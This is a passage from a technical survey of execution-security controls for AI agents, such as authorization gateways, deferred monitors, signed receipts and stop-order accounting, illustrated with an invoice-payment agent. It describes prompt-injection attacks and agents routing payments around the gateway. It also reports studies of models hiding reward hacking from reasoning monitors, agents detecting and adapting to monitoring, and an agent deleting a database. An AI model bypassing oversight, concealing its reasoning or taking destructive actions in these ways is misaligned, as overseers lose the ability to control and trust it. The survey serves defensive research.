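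*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that these measures together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks. A combined tool removes the time the model takes between calls, but it can still contain a gap if it checks a record in one step and acts in another. The survey found only one other paper on check-to-use gaps in agents, a study of ten browser agents in which a web page could change after the agent had planned its click.

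### Freezing the request

The usual remedy is to turn the request into a fixed object, authorize that object, and execute the same object. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* does this in six steps. For the payment to Harrow Print, they would work roughly as follows:

1. The gateway parses the call once, fills in any defaults, and stores the result as an action manifest, a fixed description of this one payment.
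2. It checks that each protected field, such as the payee or the approval status, has a value from a source with authority over that field.
3. It works out what the payments service will do with the request and checks that a trusted validator has authorized exactly that effect.
4. It checks that this payment may happen now, using a one-use permission that names the manifest.
5. It spends the permission and receives a lease, which allows one execution.
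6. It sends the stored payment to the payments service, which accepts payments by no other route.

The manifest includes hashes of the action and its authorizations. If anyone changes the amount after step 3, the hashes no longer match and the payment fails.

Step 6 also covers cases where the gateway and the payments service interpret the same message differently. Suppose a message contains the amount twice, once as €1,840 and once as €4,900. If the gateway reads the first value and the payments service reads the last, forwarding the original message results in a €4,900 payment that the gateway never checked. The gateway should instead build a new message from its stored fields, or reject the ambiguous one.

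The check in step 2 matters because the agent found the account number in the invoice, which an outsider wrote. CXI doesn't let such text fill a protected field until trusted code has validated the value for that specific field, for instance by comparing the account with the supplier record. Even after validation, the account number can't be used to select the tool or mark the payment as approved. In 192 test cases, checking only the call's format allowed the unauthorized action every time, while CXI allowed none and still admitted the harmless actions.

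For some tools, the text of the request is a poor description of what will happen. Freezing the command `sh reconcile.sh`, for example, doesn't prevent changes to the script it runs. When the action is a software change, CXI binds its approval to the resulting changes in the repository, including the version of the code they start from, so the same patch applied to another version needs a new approval.

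The paper's main test with live coding agents covered 400 episodes and recorded no unauthorized field, effect or execution. The agents completed the task safely in 231 episodes. In 73 others the software couldn't parse the model's output, in 61 the effect wasn't authorized, and in 35 an authorized action ran but didn't complete the task. The security result depends on every action going through the gate and on validators that recognize bad effects.

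Writing the policies is also a lot of work. Policies for 24 kinds of endpoint had to classify 149 fields. The initial audit found 18 problems, nine of them severe, including approvals written in ordinary prose and fields that could change an action's effect but weren't labeled that way. In a company's own policies, a similar mistake that went undetected could let a bad payment through even though every hash matched.

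### A payment whose recipient changes

A frozen request can also refer to something that changes. For example, the payment call might identify the supplier by number, leaving the payments service to look up the account when it pays.

- **10:00.** The agent requests €1,840 for supplier 17. Version 31 of the supplier record gives Harrow Print's account, which ends in 4410.
- **10:01.** The gateway approves the payee and amount, and holds the payment for a manager. The manager sees the account ending in 4410 and approves.
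- **10:04.** A clerk, deceived by an email, changes the account to one ending in 9023. The supplier record is now at version 32.
- **10:06.** The gateway forwards the payment.

The request at 10:06 is identical to the one at 10:00, so comparing their hashes shows no difference. The result depends on what else the gateway fixed when it made its decision.

| What the gateway binds to the approval | Result at 10:06 |
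|---|---|
| Supplier number and amount | The service pays the new account, ending in 9023 |
| Account number and amount | The service pays the old account, ending in 4410 |
| Account number, amount and record version | The service finds version 32 where it expected 31, and refuses |

Binding the account number stops this fraud, but it would cause trouble if Harrow Print really had changed banks and closed the old account. Binding the record version as well forces a new check and approval whether the change is fraudulent or real. The fraudulent account might still pass the new check if the company's policy is to accept whatever the supplier record contains. A sensible policy would require someone to phone the supplier about an account that changed two minutes ago.

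The payments service has to check the version and debit the account in a single operation. If it does these in two separate steps, the record can change between them. If a service doesn't offer a combined operation, the gateway can reread the record immediately before it forwards the payment, which might reduce the gap between check and payment from minutes to a fraction of a second. The claim should then include the assumption that the record doesn't change during the remaining gap.

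Authority can go out of date, just as an account number can. If the company lowers its payment ceiling to €1,500 at 10:05, the approval from 10:01 is no longer valid. CXI numbers each policy version and includes that number, called an epoch, in the manifest with the identity on whose behalf the action runs. The permission to execute also has an expiry time, and credentials in Silverlock's Agent Access Model expire when the task ends. A short expiry limits how long an old approval stays usable, but it can't detect a change that happens before the expiry time.

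### Holding effects until the last moment

The 10:01 decision caused trouble partly because the gateway made it five minutes early. *Kairos* postpones some decisions until just before an effect becomes irreversible. Its monitor can release an effect, refuse it, or defer it while the agent keeps working.

In the paper's example, an agent follows an online guide to set up a software project. One step is to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so the monitor can't tell from the request whether this one is malicious. It defers the write and puts the hook in a temporary copy of the project that only the agent can see. When the agent saves a version of the code, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside server. The policy blocks the transfer, and the monitor then discards the hook.

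A monitor that must decide immediately can't enforce the rule "keep this hook only if it doesn't try to steal a key", because good and bad hooks can look identical when they are written. A monitor that defers its decision can take later events into account, so it can enforce rules that the monitors in Schneider's result can't.

How the monitor holds an effect depends on the effect:

- It applies file changes to the temporary copy, then merges or discards them.
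- It can delay an outgoing request and give the agent a stand-in reply, if the agent needs only confirmation that the request succeeded.
- It has to decide at once on a request whose real answer the agent needs, such as fetching a web page.

A policy makes most of the decisions. It refuses effects that a rule forbids, and releases an effect if the values that control it come from trusted sources and the destination is allowed to receive the data. Everything else goes to an oracle, either a person or a language model, that sees the task and the record of events. The oracle can release only what the policy deferred, so it can't overturn a refusal.

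In AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection, *Kairos* reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. Without attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks, compared with 82.7% without the monitor. A version that refused every deferred effect completed only 42.7% of its tasks and stopped about the same share of attacks, so deferral made the monitor much more useful without measurably weakening security. Attackers who rewrote their injections after each failure did better, succeeding in 8.8% of cases in a separate test, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent.

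The delay was small, about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.15 milliseconds per network request. Calls to the oracle, a language model in these tests, increased token use by 17.7% in harmless runs and 33.6% under attack. The larger problem was in open-ended tasks under attack, where later steps often depended on a held effect. Tasks that continued past one held effect succeeded at 90% of their usual rate, and those that continued past two or more succeeded at 62%.

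The attack tests used simulated tools connected to the monitor through an adapter, so they tested the monitor's decisions but not the virtual machine that is supposed to prevent anything from bypassing the monitor. The prototype can also hold only one group of effects at a time, so the monitor must decide on the open group before it can hold another effect.

For the invoice agent, the monitor could hold the payment and report to the agent that the service had accepted it. If the agent then tried to email Harrow Print that the money was on its way, the monitor would have to approve or refuse the payment before releasing the email. With the frameworks Khan tested, the email could go out while the payment was still waiting. But if the monitor refused the payment, the model's context would still contain the false confirmation, because the monitor can't rewind that context. The monitor would send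 a notice that the payment did not happen, and the model would have to take account of it.

Holding the payment keeps the agent's request unchanged, but the supplier record belongs to another system and can still change. A longer hold gives the record more time to change, so the company would still need the version check when the monitor releases the payment.

### One approval, one payment

An approved payment can run twice without any change to its contents. An attacker might replay the message, the gateway might retry after a network failure, or a harness might repeat completed work after a pause, as Khan found with LangGraph. A signature doesn't prevent this, because the second copy carries the same valid signature.

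CXI's permission can be used only once. A ledger records when the gateway uses it and handles simultaneous attempts as if they had arrived one after another, so two copies of the request can't both succeed. The permission also covers the number of retries, the order of actions and the schedule. Text in an invoice saying that the first payment failed can't authorize a second one.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* tested the ledger in ten cases with 29 attempts to spend a permission. The ledger rejected 19 and recognized two as retries of earlier requests, and no action ran twice. A separate comparison suggests that the ledger and the field checks do different jobs. A version with limited permissions for each field but no ledger stopped 10 of 20 attacks, a version with a ledger but no field check stopped 8, and the full system stopped all 20. The attacks were chosen to test these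 mechanisms, so the counts don't predict how often each mechanism would matter in practice.

A ledger in the gateway can guarantee that the gateway admits a payment only once, but not that the bank pays exactly once, and the paper doesn't claim that it can. Suppose the gateway uses up the permission, forwards €1,840, and loses its connection before the confirmation arrives. The payment may have gone through, or the message may never have reached the payments service. Sending a fresh payment could pay the printer twice, and doing nothing could leave the printer unpaid.

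The payments service can resolve this with an idempotency key, an identifier that the gateway attaches to a payment and reuses on every retry. If the service has already processed the key, it returns the original result without paying again. It has to store the key permanently, or at least until no more retries can arrive, and record it together with the payment. Otherwise a crash between the two writes could leave a payment with no key. The gateway must save the key before the first attempt so it doesn't generate a new one after restarting.

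The key doesn't prevent an invoice from being paid twice if the second payment comes from a new request. If the model proposes invoice 4471 again next week, the harness will create a new call with a new key, and all the bindings will hold. The gateway needs a separate rule that each supplier's invoice number can be paid only once, and it must check invoices against a record that includes payments from the overnight folder.

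## What decisions and receipts can prove

Suppose the company's records mark the payment for invoice 4471 as "done". That could mean that the gateway allowed the payment, that the gateway sent it to the payments service, or that Harrow Print has the money. Abak (2026), in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, separates seven such facts for instructions that control an agent, such as an order to stop, but five are enough for a payment.

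| Fact | Who can attest to it | Evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided | The gateway | Its record that it allowed €1,840 | The gateway crashes before sending the payment |
| Sent | The gateway | Its record that the message left for the payments service | The network loses the message |
| Received | The payments service | Its acknowledgement, with the payment's identifier | The service rejects the payment |
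| Applied | The payments service | Its record that it instructed the bank | The bank refuses the transfer |
| Effect observed | The bank or Harrow Print | A debit or credit on an account statement | The receiving bank later returns the money |

Evidence for one row doesn't establish the next. Drawing conclusions from missing evidence is also unsafe. If the gateway never gets an acknowledgement, the message may not have arrived, but Abak also lists late delivery, a failed observer, a lost record, mismatched identifiers and deliberate suppression as possible causes.

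The two organizations in a transaction may also disagree. Mih (2026), in *Bilateral Agent Attestation*, points out that when agents from different organizations deal with each other, each organization keeps its own log, which it has an interest in and can alter. If a payment posts twice, those two logs are the evidence.

Keeping more kinds of records doesn't necessarily make a system easier to audit. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that a system is auditable because it has logs, signed tokens or other containers for evidence. The paper discusses three incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents took destructive actions, including the deletion of a database by the software company Replit's agent in July 2025. Records document each action, but no single record establishes the authority under which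 it happened. Similarly, a gateway's log can show that the gateway permitted a call, but not what the call changed in the target system.

### The fields of a receipt

A receipt is a record, usually signed, in which a named party states what it observed or did at a named crossing. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, defines a format called Acta, intended mainly for mediators of MCP traffic. The gateway's receipt for invoice 4471 might contain these fields:

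| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | `protectmcp:decision` | The receipt records an access decision |
| `tool_name` | `create_payment` | The tool that the agent asked to use |
| `decision` | `allow` | The result; the alternatives are `deny`, `rate_limit` and `require_approval` |
| `policy_digest` | A hash | The policy that the gateway claims to have applied |
| `payload_digest` | A hash and a size | The arguments of the call, in a form that a reader can check but not read |
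| `session_id` | `ses_7f8a2b` | The agent session |
| `issued_at` | `2026-09-14T10:06:00Z` | The time according to the gateway |
| `issuer_id` | A key identifier | The party that issued the receipt |
| `previousReceiptHash` | A hash | The receipt before this one |
| `signature` | Algorithm, key identifier, signature | The means of checking the other fields |

The payee and amount are missing because Farley forbids raw tool arguments in receipts, to protect private data. Only `payload_digest` links the decision to a particular payment, and the format makes that field optional. Without it, a receipt for €1,840 could also pass as a receipt for €4,900. The company should require the field and keep the original call, so that an auditor can hash the call and compare the result with the digest. Someone who knows the company's suppliers could still work out the payment by hashing likely ones until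 one matched. Adding a random value to the data before hashing it prevents this.

Another optional field, `action_ref`, lets a reader match receipts that different mediators issued for the same action. It is a hash of the agent's identity, the type of action, the permission required and the time. It doesn't cover the arguments, so it can't replace `payload_digest`.

The gateway computes `policy_digest` by hashing each policy file, listing the file names with their hashes, and hashing the list. Anyone with the files can repeat the calculation. A match shows which policy the gateway recorded as the one it used, but not whether the gateway applied it correctly. The reader also has to check that this policy was in force at the time.

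The gateway can add an `evidence` field, stating for example that the supplier record was current. Since the gateway writes this field, it can attribute the statement to anyone. Farley counts such a statement as independent only if another party signed it, the reader got that party's key from outside the receipt, and the gateway's operator doesn't control that party. Even then, the signed statement isn't tied to this payment, and the gateway could reuse it in other receipts.

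An `allow` receipt records that a call was permitted, but it isn't evidence that the tool ran. To show that it ran, the company needs a second receipt, issued after the call returns and linked to the decision. *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* (Morrow and Sogomonian, 2026) makes a similar proposal, arguing that existing methods can establish that a system was trustworthy at some moment, but not that it performed a claimed action.

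Receipts can also record the authority behind an action. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) describes a protocol in which the user signs a statement of what the agent may do, and a public log records it before the agent starts. If the clerk had signed such a statement, an auditor could compare it with the payment without relying on the company's account of what the clerk requested.

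All of these proposals are individual Internet-Drafts, works in progress submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not standards. Each expires within six months unless a new version replaces it. Farley's and Abak's drafts expire in March 2027. Details can change between versions, so a company that adopts one of these formats should record the version it uses. For example, Farley's latest draft corrects a contradiction about which bytes the signature covers, which a reviewer found by building an independent verifier. Farley's company, ScopeBlind, also makes most of the listed software that issues these receipts.

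### What a signature establishes

To sign a receipt, the gateway puts the fields into a standard order and spacing, then signs the resulting bytes with its private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature without contacting the gateway. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed those bytes and that nobody has changed them since. The signature can be valid even if the gateway never performed the recorded check or the timestamp is wrong.

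The public key has to come from a source outside the receipt. Otherwise a forger could change `deny` to `allow`, sign the altered receipt with a new private key, and include the matching public key. The signature would verify, and Farley considers such a signature worse than none because it creates false confidence. If an attacker steals the gateway's private key, every receipt signed with it becomes suspect.

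### What a hash chain establishes

A single signed receipt gives no indication of whether others are missing. The `previousReceiptHash` field addresses part of this problem by linking each receipt to the one before:

> previousReceiptHash in receipt *n* = SHA-256(receipt *n* − 1, including its signature)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone alters or removes receipt 500, the hash in receipt 501 no longer matches. Reordering the receipts also breaks the links.

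Removing receipts from the end doesn't invalidate the ones that remain. If the company deletes the last 20 of its 1,000 receipts, the other 980 still have valid signatures and links. Farley considers this the omission most worth guarding against, because the receipt an operator would most like to hide is usually recent.

To detect deleted receipts, the company has to sign a statement giving the number of receipts and the hash of the last one, and put it somewhere the company can't change it later. For example, the company could send the auditor this statement every evening. If the company stored the statement beside the receipts, whoever deleted the receipts could delete the statement too.

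The company also controls the signing key, so it could build two valid chains and show one to the auditor and the other to its bank. The auditor and the bank could detect this only by comparing the chains they received.

### What a transparency log establishes

A transparency log gives different readers a common record to compare against. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe a general design called SCITT. The IETF published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943. Unlike the drafts, it is a Proposed Standard and represents the consensus of the IETF community. Its examples come from software supply chains, but a company could register an agent's receipts in the same way:

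1. The gateway signs a statement, which can contain a hash in place of confidential data.
2. It sends the statement to a transparency service, which checks the signature and applies its own published rules for registration.
3. The service adds the statement to a log designed so that nobody can change, delete or reorder entries.
4. The service returns a signed proof that the log contains the statement.

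SCITT calls this proof a receipt, so an auditor should ask which kind of receipt a company means. In an example from the RFC, the log has eight entries and the proof for the last one contains three hashes. A reader hashes the entry, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and compares the final value with the one the service signed. In this kind of log, doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of 1,024 entries contains about ten.

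The proof establishes that the service registered this statement. The design also requires every reader to get the same sequence of entries, so the company cannot show its auditor and its bank different histories in the same log. A compromised service might break that requirement, but readers could hold it accountable by comparing its signed proofs.

Birkholz and colleagues note that issuers can register false statements, or register only some of their statements. They advise readers to reject any statement that lacks proof of registration from a service the reader trusts. That rule stops the company from later producing a receipt it never registered, but it can't force the company to register receipts that would count against it. The log's order may also differ from the order in which the gateway made its decisions.

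Signatures, chains and transparency logs protect only the records that the gateway created. If a shell command pays a supplier without going through the gateway, the gateway makes no decision and issues no receipt. The chain still has no gap, because it links only issued receipts, and the transparency service has nothing to register.

### Whether an order to stop reached every target

Missing evidence is particularly dangerous when someone tries to stop an agent. Suppose the company suspects that the invoice agent is compromised and suspends its payments at 14:00. The order has to reach both the gateway and the job that imports files from the overnight folder. If only the gateway receives it, the agent can still pay through the folder.

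Abak's draft covers orders such as stop, suspend and revoke. It treats each pairing of an instruction with a target as a separate delivery obligation, so an acknowledgement from the gateway is no evidence about the import job. Once a target has processed the order, it reports one of four outcomes:

- **APPLIED:** it carried out the order.
- **REFUSED:** it deliberately did not.
- **NO_EFFECT:** it processed the order, but nothing changed.
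- **UNKNOWN:** it can't determine which of these happened.

APPLIED is still the target's own report. To observe the effect, the company could check with the payments service whether any payments arrived from the agent between 14:00 and 15:00.

The order also can't change what has already happened. If the gateway forwarded a payment at 13:59, nobody may later record it as blocked. But the gateway can refuse to send a payment that was still waiting for a manager at 14:00.

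To find out whether an order arrived, the company compares its list of obligations with the targets' records. Each obligation goes into exactly one of seven classes:

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CONFIRMED | A record from the target matches the order |
| EXPLICIT_FAILURE | A record shows that this delivery attempt failed |
| UNCONFIRMED | No matching record had arrived by the cutoff |
| SUBSTITUTION | The target's record has different contents from the order sent |
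| CONFLICT | Valid records contradict each other |
| INVALID | A required record is malformed or fails verification |
| INDETERMINATE | The evidence is inadequate for some other reason, such as an unidentified target |

Abak then requires three sums to balance. *I* is the set of instructions, *O* the set of obligations, and *R* the set of records received from targets:

> |*I*| = instructions with at least one target + instructions with none
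>
> |*O*| = confirmed + explicit failure + unconfirmed + substitution + conflict + invalid + indeterminate
>
> |*R*| = matched + orphan + duplicate + invalid

An orphan is a record from a target that matches no expected obligation.

Suppose the company sends three orders that afternoon. It suspends payments at the gateway and the import job, tells the harness to turn off web search, and orders all sub-agents to stop when none is running. The harness acknowledges once, the gateway acknowledges twice, and the import job doesn't reply. The sums are:

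> |*I*| = 3 = 2 with targets + 1 with none
>
> |*O*| = 3 = 2 confirmed + 1 unconfirmed
>
> |*R*| = 3 = 2 matched + 1 duplicate

The sum for *I* keeps the sub-agent order in the report even though the order produced no obligations. The company also has to decide on the list of targets before it looks at the replies. If it built the list from the replies, the import job would be missing from it and delivery would look complete.

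Balanced sums still don't show that the original list was complete. If the company had forgotten the import job and listed only the gateway and the harness, every obligation would be confirmed. A report therefore has to state how well the evidence supports the list itself:

- **VERIFIED** means that the reader accepts evidence that the list covers every path the claim requires.
- **DECLARED_ONLY** means that the company or a configuration file states that the list is complete, but the reader has no accepted evidence for this.
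- **INDETERMINATE** means that the reader can't tell.

In the earlier notation, the sums account for the members of C, and these labels concern whether C includes every relevant path in P.

Abak separates the result of the accounting from the support for a claim. The result is PASS, FAIL or INCONCLUSIVE, and a claim is fully supported, conditionally supported or not supported. In the example, the import job did not respond. This rules out a PASS but isn't evidence of failure, so the result is INCONCLUSIVE. The claim that the suspension reached both targets is not supported.

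A later report can give a PASS if the import job acknowledges the order at 14:20 and the company's rules already allowed an order to have no targets. The earlier report should stay on file. But if the list of targets is DECLARED_ONLY, the claim that the suspension closed every route to the money is at best conditionally supported, even with a PASS, and the report has to name the missing evidence. A FAIL can have full support, for example if verified evidence shows that the import job refused the order. Anyone who publishes a PASS or a FAIL has to include the scope and support of the claim.

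The draft specifies what evidence to keep and how to count it, and leaves each company to decide how to respond to an uncertain result. Its reported implementations are partial and come from Abak, who is seeking independent ones.

### Reconciling 1,000 payments

The same accounting can test the gateway's receipts for ordinary payments. In September, the gateway allowed 1,000 payment calls. The company asks the payments service for its own list of completed payments and sets aside the batches that its accountants prepared themselves, recording how many it removed and why. The remaining list has 991 entries. The company matches the two sets by payment identifier and a hash of the contents:

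> Gateway: 1,000 allowed = 988 confirmed + 7 failed + 5 unconfirmed
>
> Payments service: 991 completed = 988 matched + 3 with no receipt

The service returned a definite rejection for each of the seven failures, perhaps because the supplier had closed its account. For the five unconfirmed calls, the company has received neither confirmation of payment nor a rejection. It should query the service using the original idempotency keys instead of sending new payments.

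Twelve allowed calls have no completed payment, but the gateway allowed only nine more payments than the service completed, because three completed payments have no receipts. Comparing only the totals would wrongly suggest that, after subtracting the seven known failures, only two calls are left to find.

An auditor who starts from the gateway's records can't find those three extra payments, because no receipt leads to them. The auditor looks up each of the 1,000 receipts and assigns each a result, and the sums balance. Every signature is valid, the chain is intact, and the transparency log contains every receipt. An auditor can find the extra payments only by starting from the service's list and looking for a receipt for each entry.

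Several things could explain them:

| Possible explanation | What to check | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote a file to the overnight folder | The source of the payment and the author of the file | The published exclusion covers the payment, but the agent avoided the gateway |
| A shell command used another copy of the credential | The network address the service recorded | The claim is false, and so is its assumption about the credential |
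| The gateway sent a payment twice | Another payment with the same payee, amount and invoice number | One decision led to two payments |
| The gateway lost a receipt, or someone deleted it | The gateway's other logs and the totals sent to the auditor | The check may have happened, but its receipt is missing |
| An identifier changed on the way | The payees, amounts and times of the five unconfirmed calls | The payment may belong to one of those calls |
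| The gateway allowed the payment on 31 August | August's receipts | The two lists cover slightly different periods |
| An employee paid through the service's website | The user account on the payment | The agent wasn't involved |

If all three payments belonged to unconfirmed calls, the gateway's counts would become 991 confirmed, 7 failed and 2 unconfirmed, and every payment would have a receipt. The company would need more than matching amounts to link the payments to those calls, because two invoices can be for the same sum.

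A missing receipt therefore doesn't prove that the agent avoided the gateway, but the company can't assume one of the harmless explanations. Until it has explained all three payments, the September records don't support its claim that every payment call passed through the gateway. If the service's records show that even one payment came directly from the container, the claim is false for that month.

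The comparison depends on the service's log being independent. Abak requires that the party under scrutiny control neither the observer nor the means of writing the observer's records, and warns that a different process name or signing key doesn't establish this. A payments firm's own database probably qualifies, but a spreadsheet the firm exports to a folder the agent can edit does not. The auditor should therefore get the list directly from the firm.

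The payments firm might also have made mistakes or have reasons to hide them, and its log doesn't include payments made through the bank's website. A bank statement can reveal both problems. Even if every debit had a receipt, that would cover only September's payments. The agent may not have tried another route that month, so the company still needs coverage tests that deliberately try other routes.

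## Hidden state and side channels that the claim leaves open

The September reconciliation accounts for the company's payments, but not for everything that influenced them or that they revealed. Hidden state is information that influences the agent without appearing at any declared crossing. Information can also leave unnoticed through a side channel, which is an unintended signal such as the timing or size of a message. A covert channel uses such a signal, or the free choices within an allowed message, to send information on purpose. A gateway that checks every payment can miss all of these, so the company has to make them observable, limit their effects, or declare them as residuals.

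### Five kinds of hidden state

| Hidden state | Can the company observe it? | How to limit its effects | What remains a residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in the model's weights | No | Compare important values with company records | Why the model proposed the action |
| Activations, the numbers a model computes during a call | Only if the company runs the model itself | Check the resulting action | What most of the numbers mean |
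| Reasoning that the provider withholds | Only if the provider agrees to return it | Check the resulting action | The withheld text |
| The provider's caches and stored sessions | Partly | Send the full record with each request; separate the caches | What the provider keeps and for how long |
| State inside remote tools | Partly, by querying the tool | Recheck important values when the action runs | Anything the tool doesn't report |

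He and Yu's closed-input capture excludes what a model learned in training, which is stored in its weights, so the company relies on the gateway to catch a wrong account number. The gateway can check a choice only if the company has something to compare it with. If two invoices are due and the model pays one first, the company cannot tell from any record whether training influenced the order.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can record the model's activations, but a gateway can't compare them directly with a payment rule. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to estimate some properties of a model's state from its activations. A probe's estimate could justify holding a payment for review, but it would be weak grounds for allowing one.

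Stored sessions are easier to deal with. Some providers let a harness continue a conversation by sending an identifier in place of the earlier text, so the model receives text that did not pass through the company's systems on that call. If the harness sends the whole conversation each time instead, a mediator can read the earlier text as part of an ordinary model request. This makes the requests larger, and the provider may still keep a copy.

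Remote tools hold state such as the payments service's queue and its own spending limits. Querying the service before each payment reveals part of this state, but the values can change before the payment is made, so the most important ones need the same version check as the supplier record.

### A cache that several customers share

A provider's cache can leak information as well as hide it. To save work, the provider stores what a model computed for the beginning of a long prompt, then reuses it when another prompt begins with the same text. The reply includes the number of input tokens (word fragments) that came from the cache. If customers share a cache, one can send a document and learn from this number whether another has recently sent the same document.

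*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports tests for this leak in gateways that serve many customers through one provider credential. The basic test uses four requests from two accounts that the researchers control. Account A sends a newly generated text, account B sends the same text, A repeats it, and B sends something unrelated. If the provider separates the accounts, the cached-token counts are 0, 0, *h*, 0, where *h* is the number of reused tokens. If the counts are 0, *h*, *h*, 0, account B has read cache state that A created.

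Sun and colleagues connected five open-source gateways to OpenAI and Anthropic. All five leaked in this way when customers shared a credential, and none gave customers separate credentials by default. On OpenRouter, a commercial service that forwards requests to many providers, the test found reads between accounts for 12 of 28 model labels, which together carried about a third of the eligible traffic.

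Caches usually accept only long texts, but this does little to protect agents because their standing instructions and tool descriptions are long and often public. A positive result shows that some customer sharing the cache sent the text recently, but not which customer. Recovering text that the attacker doesn't already have is much harder because it requires precise counts, a stable route and enough budget for many requests. Sun and colleagues did it on one live route, for a planted target that carried 16 bits.

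The invoice company would have the same problem if its model gateway used one credential for both the invoice agent and another agent that handles personnel files. A second key might not help, because OpenAI separates caches by organization and Anthropic by workspace, with at most 100 workspaces in an organization. A gateway with more customers than separate caches has to let some customers share one, unless it adds a label derived from each customer's verified identity to every cache lookup and write. In a replay of agent requests, placing the label after the public part of the prompt preserved most of the savings from caching and raised the modeled cost by 1.7% to 2.5%.

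### Governing actions without reading the reasoning

Because so much stays hidden, some researchers would base oversight on what crosses the boundary rather than on the model's reasoning. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) support this with a counting argument in *AI Space Physics*. An observer who receives at most *R* bits per step can distinguish at most 2^(*Rt*) histories after *t* steps. If the number of possible hidden states grows faster than that, some different states must produce identical records, and no analysis of the records can tell them apart. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that the argument weakens if the hidden state stays bounded or if oversight capacity grows equally fast.

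They instead require a decision and a record before anything takes effect outside the system, and they count a gain in authority as such an effect. An agent that installs a payment connector and attaches a credential can now make payments, even if it has not yet paid anyone. Their rules therefore require the mediator to decide on the installation itself, which makes one kind of hidden state observable before the agent uses it. The approach needs a complete list of channels, and they say omitting one invalidates any claim of completeness.

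Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, describe a way to use a model's explanation without trusting it. The model fills in a form that names the tool, the expected effect, the risk, the rules that permit the action and any untrusted text that it depends on. The server compares these entries with facts that it holds independently. For an amount, the test is

> amount in the call ≤ amount in the explanation ≤ amount that the user's request permits.

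If the clerk's request permits up to €2,500 and the model declares a payment of at most €2,000, a call for €1,840 passes. A call for €2,200 fails, even though the clerk's request permits it, because the proposed payment doesn't match the one the model declared.

The server chooses allow, review or deny, and always chooses deny if it finds a contradiction with a hard fact. It then applies the strictest of this result, the ordinary permission check and the controls on the effect. An explanation can therefore make a decision stricter but never more lenient. If the model declares high uncertainty, the server sends the action for review, but declaring low uncertainty has no effect.

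Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, 96 of which contained a hard contradiction. A version that accepted any written justification let 60 of the 96 through. Checking only that the form was complete let 55 through, and comparing the form with the call's tool, resource and amount let 35 through. The full comparison let none through. Zhu and Wang derived the expected results from the same rules that the software implements, so the test shows that the software follows its rules but provides little evidence of how many real attacks it would stop.

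The models also have to complete the form properly. In a pilot with four hosted models, the result matched the expected one in 71 of 96 first attempts and in 66 of 96 after feedback and a chance to repair the form, so the extra round didn't help. The failures include malformed output, provider errors and wrong statements.

Like the other designs, this one assumes complete mediation and correct facts on the server. It also compares actions only with records, so it cannot detect an action that comes from a bad plan but agrees with every record.

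### What stated reasoning can add

A line hidden in an email could lead the agent to pay a genuine invoice three weeks early. The payee, account, amount and invoice number would all be correct. If the clerk's request doesn't mention dates, the gateway has no basis for blocking the payment. The model's reasoning might mention the email, in which case a monitor that reads the reasoning could hold the payment.

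Some evidence suggests that monitoring a model's reasoning helps catch misbehavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by passing the tests without solving the problem. A second model caught the cheating far more often when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it could read only its actions. But when the researchers also penalized the first model in training for reasoning that revealed cheating, it eventually learned to keep cheating without showing it in its reasoning.

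Reasoning can be incomplete even without such training. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may do better or worse.

A model may also work out that someone is monitoring it. *Causality Laundering* cites a 2026 study by Jiralerspong, Kondrup and Bengio in which agents inferred hidden monitoring from blocked actions alone. If an agent then changes what it writes, the monitor becomes less reliable once it starts to intervene.

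These findings support using a model's reasoning to hold a payment, but it should not be used to release one that the gateway would otherwise refuse. A suspicious passage is a good reason for a hold because a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a manager's time. A passage that seems innocent may leave out what influenced the model.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The study of covert channels goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), in which Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants it to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson noticed that access checks on files are not enough. The program could hide information in the bill it legitimately sends, or it could vary how heavily it uses the machine while another program measures the load. He called channels like the second one "covert",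 meaning that nobody had intended them for communication.

For the invoice agent, a payment is a legitimate message, like the bill, and its category code or timing could also carry other information. An outsider can measure the agent's network traffic, like the machine's load, without reading any of it.

Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine what the program puts into these channels and have the operating system enforce that choice. This requires listing the channels first, so it has the same difficulty as the inventory of crossings.

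### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the contents of a message but usually not its length or timing. Hosted models make this worse by streaming each reply in small pieces as they produce it. An observer on the network, such as an internet provider, then sees a long series of sizes and intervals that depend on the words. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

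McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to detect one sensitive topic across 28 commercially hosted models. They asked each model 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version many times, and mixed in more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on packet sizes and the intervals between packets. For 17 of the 28 models, the area under the precision-recall curve exceeded 98%, where 100% means that a classifier can find every target conversation without false alarms.

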